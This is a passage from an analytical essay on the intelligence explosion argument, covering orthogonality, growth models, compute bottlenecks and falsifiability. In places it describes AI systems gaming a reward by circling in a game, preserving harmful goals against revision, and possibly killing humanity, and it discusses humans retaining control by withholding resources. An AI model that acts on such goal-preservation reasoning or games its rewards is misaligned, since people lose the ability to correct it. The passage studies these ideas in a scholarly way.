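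Müller and Cannon think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 is about *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, and more of it. Premise 2, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal a system is given. An argument whose key word changes meaning between premises is invalid, like the argument that feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark.

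Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If that meaning is instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful. A chess program can be superhuman and still threaten nobody, because it processes only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

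If it is general intelligence, premise 2 is doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that exceeds people at practically everything should be able to do so too. If it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent at Go, it should also be able to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. They write that the line between these two kinds of thinking "seems to be arbitrary."

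Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider anything, but it has only its present goal by which to judge whether another goal is better. If a machine that wants only paperclips considers devoting itself to protecting ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to carry on. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal, and offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees at once because changing its goal leads to more paperclips.

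Dung makes a similar reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishing the ability to revise a goal from the motive to revise it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about their conclusions. Müller and Cannon can answer that people do care, at least sometimes. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause.

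Dung's evidence from AI is better. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a score, and engineers can train it on almost any score they choose. Some systems have become extremely good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles forever, and their goal did not become more sensible as their skill grew.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers disagree about all three claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. Dung argues that even internalism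 offers no protection. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would say that its moral judgement was not sincere, but this would not help the victims.

So the charge of equivocation fails. We can use general intelligence in both premises, as long as being able to question a goal doesn't give a system a reason to abandon it. But this only shows that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people start from this theoretical possibility and end up treating hostile AI as likely. Dung also leaves open whether engineers could teach a system the full range of a superintelligence's skills whatever they chose to reward. If they couldn't, its abilities would place some limits on its goals.

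Müller and Cannon's distinction between instrumental and general intelligence also helps clarify what an intelligence explosion would require, a question they don't pursue. Unlike playing chess, designing better AI involves deciding which problems are worth solving and noticing when the whole approach is wrong. That work takes general intelligence, not just skill at achieving a given goal. An intelligence explosion therefore needs machines that can do it, whatever their goals turn out to be.

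### The evidence of 2026

In 2017 Chollet claimed that all intelligence is specialised, citing the AI of the time, which could play Go or sort images into 10,000 categories but do little else. That evidence no longer holds, because by late 2026 a single model can write software, prove theorems and discuss either, and AI systems have proved major conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle.

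These results count against the view that machines need a human body or childhood before they can do original mathematics. Chollet also wrote of civilisation developing superhuman AIs "collectively over centuries", which now looks much too slow, at least for mathematics. A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that the models learned from people's writing, and so inherited what those people had learned through their bodies. That may be true, but if a machine can get the benefits of a body by reading, its lack of one is not much of an obstacle.

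We can learn far less from the theorems about experiments, factories and institutions. A mathematician needs almost no equipment, and a computer can check a finished proof without information from the outside world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) explains why most other subjects are different. A system can get better at prediction by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. Benthall argues that a system can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions without learning from data, which it can get only by interacting with whatever it is studying.

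Benthall concludes that worry about an intelligence explosion is misplaced, but this doesn't follow, because although the limits exist, he doesn't show that they are close. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and notes that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. Still, Benthall is right that thinking can't replace data. In 2017, Yudkowsky asked why a superhuman AI couldn't solve protein folding and then deploy whatever biological systems it liked. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of a protein's shape in 2020, but biologists still have to make proteins and test them in cells, and companies still have to run trials of new drugs and get regulatory approval.

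AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, so they need no patients or test tubes, but large ones take a lot of time and hardware. Its answers are also harder to check than a proof. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and graded the results themselves. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when to start again. The study tests the ability that an intelligence explosion needs, but it covered only models available that summer, so it can't show that later models will fail too.

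### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. It might be a single model, a model with its tools, a team of agents, or a whole company including its staff. The answer changes what we count as outside help. If the "self" is one model, then new chips, a human's choice of research question and a program that checks proofs all come from outside. If it is the company, only the chips come from outside. If it is civilisation, there is no outside help, and self-improvement has been going on for thousands of years, as Chollet said.

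Wherever we draw the boundary, something inside it has to tell good changes from bad ones. Salvaggio cites a technical paper according to which every loop of this kind relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement. A proof checker provides an excellent signal, and a benchmark provides a fairly good one for programming. Nobody has an equally good signal for whether a research direction is worth a year's work. Salvaggio expects a closed loop without such a signal to behave like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, amplifying whatever it picks up until only noise remains.

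Companies now run AI agents in large teams, and both sides can claim these teams as evidence. Chollet and Heylighen can say that the best results come from many agents with software tools and a library of human knowledge, which is a small society rather than an isolated mind. Yudkowsky can reply that his argument never required an isolated mind. He wrote in 2017 that it matters little whether we picture a hundred agents or one, if together they pursue goals coherently. Good's argument doesn't require the ultraintelligent machine to be a single program either.

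A team of agents also avoids some of the limits that Chollet saw in human societies. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a mathematician, but a company with enough chips can start a thousand more agents in an afternoon. However, agents that run on the same model have had the same training, while mathematicians have had different teachers and made different mistakes. Salvaggio warns that such agents tend to converge on the same ideas, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how much a team can discover.

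A more informative test would be to see what happens when people stop contributing. If a team of agents kept producing better successors after people had stopped choosing its questions and correcting its mistakes, a society of agents would be doing what Good expected of his machine. If the team stalled until people supplied new ideas, data or equipment, its improvement would still depend on human civilisation. People would then also keep some power to stop it, which is why Jebari and Lundborg think human organisations could control AI. That power depends on people still controlling what the machines need and being willing to withhold it.

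## How a feedback loop becomes an explosion, and when it fades

If machines did all AI research without human help, they would be improving themselves, but progress could still speed up, hold steady or fade. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps the machines make the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to make.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's 2014 book combines these two influences in a single relation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives as:

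Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into improving the system, with better work counting for more. *Recalcitrance* is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The relation predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities change, and Bostrom does so in an example:

1. At first, people apply a constant amount of effort, and the system's intelligence doubles every 18 months.
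2. Steady doubling adds more units each year than the year before, although the effort is the same. Recalcitrance must therefore be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by another unit.
3. The system begins to contribute effort of its own, in proportion to its intelligence. At the *crossover*, it contributes as much as all the people do.
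4. After the crossover, recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way.

Let *y* be the system's intelligence, with *y* = 1 at the crossover. People contribute one unit of effort and the system contributes *y*, which makes 1 + *y* altogether. Recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*y*. Dividing effort by recalcitrance gives

dy/dt = k · y(1 + y)

Here dy/dt is the speed at which *y* grows, and k is ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month, which makes *y* double every 18 months when only people contribute. Starting from *y* = 1, the solution after *t* months is

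y = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Intelligence doubles in about 7.5 months, and the next three doublings take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. At 18 months the denominator reaches zero and *y* becomes infinite.

The explosion depends on the assumption that each gain makes the next one easier. We can see this by keeping everything else in the example the same and changing only what happens to recalcitrance after the crossover:

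| Effort needed for the next unit | Time to double | Intelligence after 18 months | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises | 7.5 months | infinite | just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 3 | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15.4 months | 2.1 | more than 2,000 years |

In every row, the machine improves itself and contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence. Benthall analyses the bottom row and points out that growth in that case approaches a straight line. He is wrong, though, to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom writes that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough.

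Bostrom offered the 18-month curve only as an illustration, but he did think a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than a slower one. He admitted that nobody knew much about recalcitrance around the human level. He expected it to be low there partly because a project could buy more hardware, and because a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet. Thorstad replies that such gains are plausible but that Bostrom gives no reason to think they would continue for long enough. The gain from reading the internet has also largely been used up, because companies trained their models on much of it long before those models could do AI research.

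### The threshold

Economists describe the same problem with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held constant. For a self-improving technology, the output is the pace of improvement and the input is the level the technology has already reached. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three cases, assuming that outside inputs do not grow:

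- **Below 1:** growth fades. If a 1 per cent better technology improves only 0.8 per cent faster, the percentage growth rate falls as the technology advances.
- **Exactly 1:** growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain in each period.
- **Above 1:** growth accelerates. If the elasticity stays at, say, 1.2, the technology reaches infinity at a finite date.

In Bostrom's example the elasticity is 1.5 at the crossover and rises towards 2.

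We find the strength of a loop with several links by multiplying the links' elasticities. In the earlier example, the link from algorithms to AI capability had an elasticity of 6 and the link from capability to research effort had one of 0.1, so the loop's strength was 0.6. If any link has an elasticity of zero, the whole loop has a strength of zero. This would happen if more capable AI did nothing for research, however quickly capability rose.

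The elasticities of separate feedback loops add together. Better algorithms also affect the search for further algorithms directly, whoever does the searching. They supply ideas to build on, but the problems that remain are harder. If this direct effect has an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and growth fades. A moderate increase in AI's usefulness to researchers can push the total past 1. If it rises by half, so that each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.15 per cent to research effort, the total becomes 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and growth accelerates.

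In a third loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower than loops that involve only software.

The elasticity determines whether growth speeds up, but not how fast it starts. A technology that doubles every week with an elasticity of 0.9 will transform the world long before one that doubles every century with an elasticity of 1.1. This is why Bostrom could think a fast takeoff was possible even with rising recalcitrance. Rapid progress in AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an accelerating loop.

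### Why early growth is poor evidence

Let *A* be the level of a technology that starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A^e, where *e* is the elasticity. Small differences in *e* eventually matter enormously, but for a while they hardly show:

| Elasticity | After 1 unit of time | After 2 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.49 | 5.38 | 18.9 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 148 |
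| 1.2 | 3.05 | 12.9 | 3,125 | infinite |

If the technology starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, one unit of time is about eleven months.

After one unit of time, the accelerating technology is only 23 per cent ahead of the fading one. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that include both threefold and tenfold gains, partly because the estimates cover different parts of the training process. People who expect an explosion and people who expect progress to fade could therefore both see the first year's results as support for their view.

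The percentage growth rate is more informative than the level. After one unit of time, the growth rate has fallen by 17 per cent if the elasticity is 0.8 and risen by 25 per cent if it is 1.2. But this comparison works only if outside inputs stay constant, and they haven't. Each year, the leading laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold. Faster progress might come from the extra people and chips rather than a stronger loop.

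### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published *Doomsday* in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted the equation dN/dt = aN^(1+k) to 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958. The best fit had k close to 1, which means an elasticity of about 2. The elasticity in Bostrom's model approaches the same value.

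The idea behind the equation was reasonable. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that bacteria with unlimited food grow exponentially, but people can also think. More people have more ideas, and those ideas let the world support more people.

The date arrived last month, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, who studies populations at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the original paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. He expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population in check, according to Rocha (2026) in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he was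 using the equation to get attention.

In 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the population was slightly ahead of the curve's prediction, according to Willms. But the feedback loop had already broken. The population's growth rate had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and was down to about 1.5 per cent by 1994, when the curve required about 3 per cent. Anyone tracking only population size would have thought the theory was doing well, a quarter of a century after the growth rate had stopped rising.

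Thorstad uses this case to warn against assuming that fast growth will last. He cites a 2019 United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 2024 projection is lower, with a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The warning is fair, since population growth had accelerated for two thousand years and that did not mean it would keep accelerating for another seventy.

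However, the population loop broke because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, not because they ran out of food or ideas. AI may not face a similar limit. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that technological progress stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, and that AI might restore the acceleration by turning money into researchers. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its models, and companies have so far shown no sign of wanting to run fewer copies. This doesn't settle whether those copies would find new ideas fast enough.

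### Thorstad's reasons to expect growth to fade

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. His examples are striking:

- **Drugs:** each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
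- **Crops:** developed countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in yields per acre fell by 15 per cent.
- **Computer chips:** research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law) only because companies put far more money and people into the work.

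Thorstad is right that these figures undermine part of Bostrom's example, which assumed that constant effort had kept computing capacity doubling. But correcting the mistake makes little difference to the result. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Over the same period, each percentage gain became 18 times harder. If twice the effort finds improvements twice as fast, these two numbers imply an elasticity of about 0.8 with constant research effort, compared with the 1 implied by Bostrom's assumption. If we change only this value in his model, intelligence reaches infinity after about 23 months rather than 18.

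This seems paradoxical because "harder to find" can mean two things. The same percentage increase in transistors took 18 times more effort in 2014 than in 1971, but each additional transistor took far less. Bostrom's recalcitrance measures effort per unit, so it fell for transistors, although Thorstad writes that it rose.

The examples also leave out the loop that matters most to Good's argument, in which improvements produce better researchers. A better drug or wheat variety does not make anyone better at developing the next one. These industries therefore show how quickly ideas get harder to find without that loop. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the elasticity in these industries is well below 1, and that studies of AI algorithms suggest the same when they leave out AI's own contribution to research. An explosion depends on whether that contribution is large enough to make up the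 difference. If the elasticity is 0.8, as estimated for chips, each 1 per cent gain would have to add just over 0.2 per cent to research effort.

Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He says the difficulty lies in the problem, so replacing human researchers with machines can't remove it. He is right, which is why the elasticity starts at 0.8 rather than 1. But researchers can improve faster than the problem gets harder.

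#### Performance that rises more slowly than its inputs

Thorstad's best reply is that intelligence does not rise in step with transistors. The number of transistors in the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, computing power had grown exponentially but performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence works the same way, he argues, even exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

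But a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. In chess and Go ratings, for example, each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so if a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds improve exponentially. As with the choice of *G*, the strength of the loop is the same on either scale. Thorstad would need to show that the extra performance contributes too little to research, which can't be determined from the shape of a performance graph.

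Thorstad asked his opponents for a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had supplied one. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is such a measure, although the choice of scale matters there too.

#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a program has ten parts that take equally long, and we make nine of them instantaneous, the program runs only ten times faster. He thinks self-improvement could be limited in the same way, because building better hardware requires mining materials, constructing factories and generating power, and it is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times faster overnight.

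Cunningham and colleagues apply this idea to algorithms. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. A process already running at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can also at most double its efficiency. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which the elasticity rises above 1 for a while and then drops back. One spurt could still be large, and another might follow if AI learned to improve the process that was limiting progress.

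Finally, there are physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, more densely packed circuits are harder to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits are real, but their importance, like that of the limits Benthall described, depends on how close they are.

#### Which of the figures are out of date

The crop figures end in 1991, the chip figures in 2014 and the drug figures in the 2000s. The age of the crop and chip data matters little, because they illustrate a general pattern and nobody has found that it reversed. The decline in new drugs per dollar did stop around 2010, though approvals remain far more expensive than in the 1950s.

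The performance survey is more out of date. It described what weather forecasters had gained from running the same kind of physical simulation on larger computers. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which had learned from decades of past weather, made ten-day forecasts in under a minute on a single chip and beat the leading conventional system on most measures. A new method can therefore achieve what would have taken an enormous increase in computing power with the old one. However, GraphCast relied on data that conventional models had helped to produce, so the gain depended partly on the old method.

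Thorstad's expectation that chip progress would slow is also a poor guide to how much computing power AI companies have. Their total computing power has grown rapidly even as transistors have become harder to shrink, because they have bought many more chips. But this growth depends on money and electricity and can't continue at the same rate indefinitely.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky thinks the outcome depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system could reinvest its thinking in faster hardware, bigger "brains" or better algorithms.

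He explains how the returns might be too low. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last. Suppose a machine that invests work *w* gains only the natural logarithm of *w*. With *w* = 1,000, it gains about 6.908. If it adds that gain to its work and tries again, it gains about 6.915. Further rounds barely increase the gain, even though the machine reinvests all of it.

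Yudkowsky does not think each step in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last, and his main evidence is human evolution. If it were, the later steps should have taken evolution far longer than the earlier ones. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make similar improvements to itself, so we may underestimate the returns on such improvements if we judge by human history.

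Yudkowsky admits that this version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve between apes and humans. But an intelligence explosion would take place above the human level, where evolution has left no record. Evolutionary changes also played out in millions of living animals, while an AI company has to pay for its experiments.

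He also uses a nuclear reactor to explain why speed and the strength of feedback are different. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. *k* is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces in this way. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. This makes *k* different from an elasticity, which produces faster-than-exponential growth when it is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

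The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as the delayed neutrons appeared. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before each improvement is like the reactor when its reaction depends on delayed neutrons. An AI that can rewrite its own software might improve itself many times in the time it takes to build one factory. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that intelligence will behave like uranium. An intelligent system, unlike uranium, can look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, which strengthens his case. His case is weaker in another respect, because nobody has a theory of intelligence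 that allows the kind of calculation Enrico Fermi made for the reactor. Fermi, who led the experiment, understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that the reaction would sustain itself once the pile had 57 layers.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

A shortage of computing power for experiments is the most obvious thing that could slow an AI down. If AI systems did all the thinking in AI research, a company could have millions of researchers but no additional chips to test their ideas on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how much this would matter.

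The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and researchers, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive compared with computing power, and the company then uses 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are good substitutes, and extra thinking can largely make up for a lack of experiments, for example by helping researchers choose and design them better. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and even unlimited thinking can raise research effort only up to a ceiling set by the available computing power.

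With such a ceiling, algorithmic progress could explode only if it made further progress easier so quickly that a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu reasonably find this implausible.

They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They then looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as wages rose and computing power became cheaper. They did this in two ways:

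- **Counting computing power:** the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing power are good substitutes. An explosion driven by software alone would be possible.
- **Counting large experiments:** here Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then be almost useless without more experiments, and an explosion driven by software alone would be very unlikely.

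The results differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper, while an experiment on the scale of the largest models became much more expensive. As computing power got cheaper, companies bought more of it per employee. This looks like substituting computing power for researchers, unless the companies needed all of it to keep running experiments on ever larger models.

We can't tell from the data which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed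 over time. The assumption is a particular problem for the version that counts large experiments, because a fixed ratio means that every company could run the same number of them every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

The more favourable estimate isn't robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. In their model, a value below 1 means that computing power would eventually limit the loop, yet they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

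Even then, the limit could be a long way off. Suppose that computing power and researchers start out equally important, and that computing power stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, unlimited researchers can at most double the research effort. If it is 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original effort, and a thousandfold increase in researchers raises effort about 17-fold. Both values imply a bottleneck, but only the bottleneck at 0.5 would stop an intelligence explosion near its beginning.

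Better estimates will probably have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could do it more cheaply by varying the number of AI agents instead.

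## Whether any observation could count against the argument

An experiment to test the intelligence explosion argument is worth funding only if some possible result would count against it. Critics suspect that none would, because believers could take faster AI progress as the start of the explosion and still expect one later if progress slowed.

### Popper's criterion

In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out at least one possible observation. Supporting evidence is not enough, because people can find support for almost any theory if they look for it.

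Popper criticised the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who gives his life trying to save the child needs to prove he dares to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fitted both men, neither man's behaviour could count against it. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure that Newton's physics gave. Astronomers who photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919 might have found the smaller figure or no bending at all, which would have counted against the theory, but they found roughly what Einstein had predicted.

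Popper did not think that untestable ideas were false or useless. The idea that matter consists of atoms was untestable for about two thousand years before it became science. So if Good's paragraph was untestable in 1965, that did not refute it.

A claim that something will happen *some day* fails Popper's rule because no observation could refute it. Popper's example was the claim that some sequence of Latin verses, recited in the right way at the right time and place, will summon the devil. A lifetime of failed recitations would not refute this, because there would always be more verses to try. Likewise, even ten thousand years without an intelligence explosion would not refute the claim that one will happen some day, though a single explosion would prove it.

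The rule also has trouble with theories that do forbid something, because nobody can test a theory on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 that a prediction always relies on auxiliary assumptions too, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the theory or one of the assumptions is wrong. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew about all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's accounted for the difference in 1915.

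The intelligence explosion argument needs many auxiliary assumptions, and Chalmers's defeaters are ways in which some of them can fail. If no explosion happens, a defender who blames a defeater is sometimes right to do so, as Le Verrier was when he attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet instead of rejecting Newton's theory.

### Lakatos's test

To distinguish Neptune from Vulcan, Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos suggested judging a whole *research programme* over time instead of a single theory at one moment. A programme has a core that its supporters won't give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust to protect it. The programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain facts that people already know.

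This test is fairer to new ideas than Popper's, because it lets supporters repair them. But Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover, so it might be reasonable to stay with one for a while, and he could not say for how long. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the test never rules out staying with a programme.

The intelligence explosion argument has a mixed record as a research programme. In the 1960s, Good made the bold prediction that machines would take over the work of designing machines, and by late 2026 much of it has come true. But this doesn't help us choose between an explosion and its main rival, the view that AI progress will fade, because someone who holds that view can also expect machines to do the research.

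The argument's "protective belt", Lakatos's term for the assumptions that can be revised to save a core claim, has changed a lot. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and others expected a fairly small program to rewrite its own code. Companies instead trained enormous models on human writing and ran groups of them together in data centres, and supporters adapted the argument after the fact. The revised argument has since led economists to a prediction that their rivals reject. If AI's contribution to research becomes large enough, algorithms should improve by a larger percentage each year, even without extra people or chips. If this happens, the research programme will look progressive in Lakatos's sense, because it will have correctly predicted something new.

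### The four versions of the claim

Whether an observation can count against the argument depends heavily on which version of it someone is defending.

| Version | What would count against it | What a defender could still say |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible:** an explosion could happen | A law of physics or a theorem that rules it out | Very little, if the proof is sound |
| **Conditional:** an explosion would follow once machines did all AI research | Machines do all of it, with steady supplies of chips and money, and each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last | The machines were not able enough, or something held them back |
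| **Probable:** an explosion is likely | Good evidence that the feedback loop is weak, or that nobody will build the machine | The evidence will look different when machines are more capable |
| **Dated:** an explosion will happen by a stated year | The year ends without one | The date was wrong, but the argument was right |

Almost no observation could count against the claim that an intelligence explosion is possible. This is a minor fault, because the claim is so modest. It becomes a problem when someone argues that an explosion is probable and then, when criticized, defends only the claim that it is possible.

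The conditional claim is the most important to test, and it can be tested before machines do all the research. A defender could predict today that once AI agents do nine tenths of a laboratory's research work, its algorithms should improve by a larger percentage each year, after allowing for extra staff and chips. If the percentage fell for three years in a row, the prediction would be wrong. The test has to use percentages because an explosion and a fading process have similar early growth curves. The defender also has to set the nine-tenths and three-year thresholds in advance.

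A forecast is harder to test when it is given as a probability. If someone gives an explosion a 70 per cent chance and none happens, that doesn't prove them wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom), AI researchers' term for the probability that AI will destroy humanity, with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used London parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check this by repeating the sums with the same records. There are no records of civilisations that built ultraintelligent machines, so we can check a probability for the explosion only indirectly, by testing the argument's premises and the forecaster's other predictions.

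Even a dated forecast can be hard to test if its terms have more than one meaning. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, includes a guess by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, that by December 2026 the loop of recursive self-improvement on algorithms would "probably be closed". December 2026 has arrived, and people can still disagree about whether he was right. The loop has closed in the broad sense of recursive self-improvement, in which AI only has to help, but not in Anthropic's strict sense.

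MIRI's *The Problem* makes a less definite prediction. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says MIRI would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. But a long delay, like Good's missed dates, would count only against the predicted timing.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The most forceful recent version of the complaint is about a related argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The three critics run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and they begin by noting that people tell them their work will destroy the world. Their commercial interest in the answer is a good reason to check their reasoning carefully, but not to reject it.

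The critics mainly dispute the book's claim about what AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods produce AI with strange goals that nobody chose, and that such an AI would kill everyone once it became powerful enough. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children and ended up with people who like ice cream and use birth control. This claim is separate from the intelligence explosion argument, since someone could accept it and still expect AI to improve slowly, or expect an explosion and think that the resulting machine would be kind.

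Barnett and colleagues criticize the book for using parables where it should use data. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument for alien goals has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but it cites almost no research on real AI systems.

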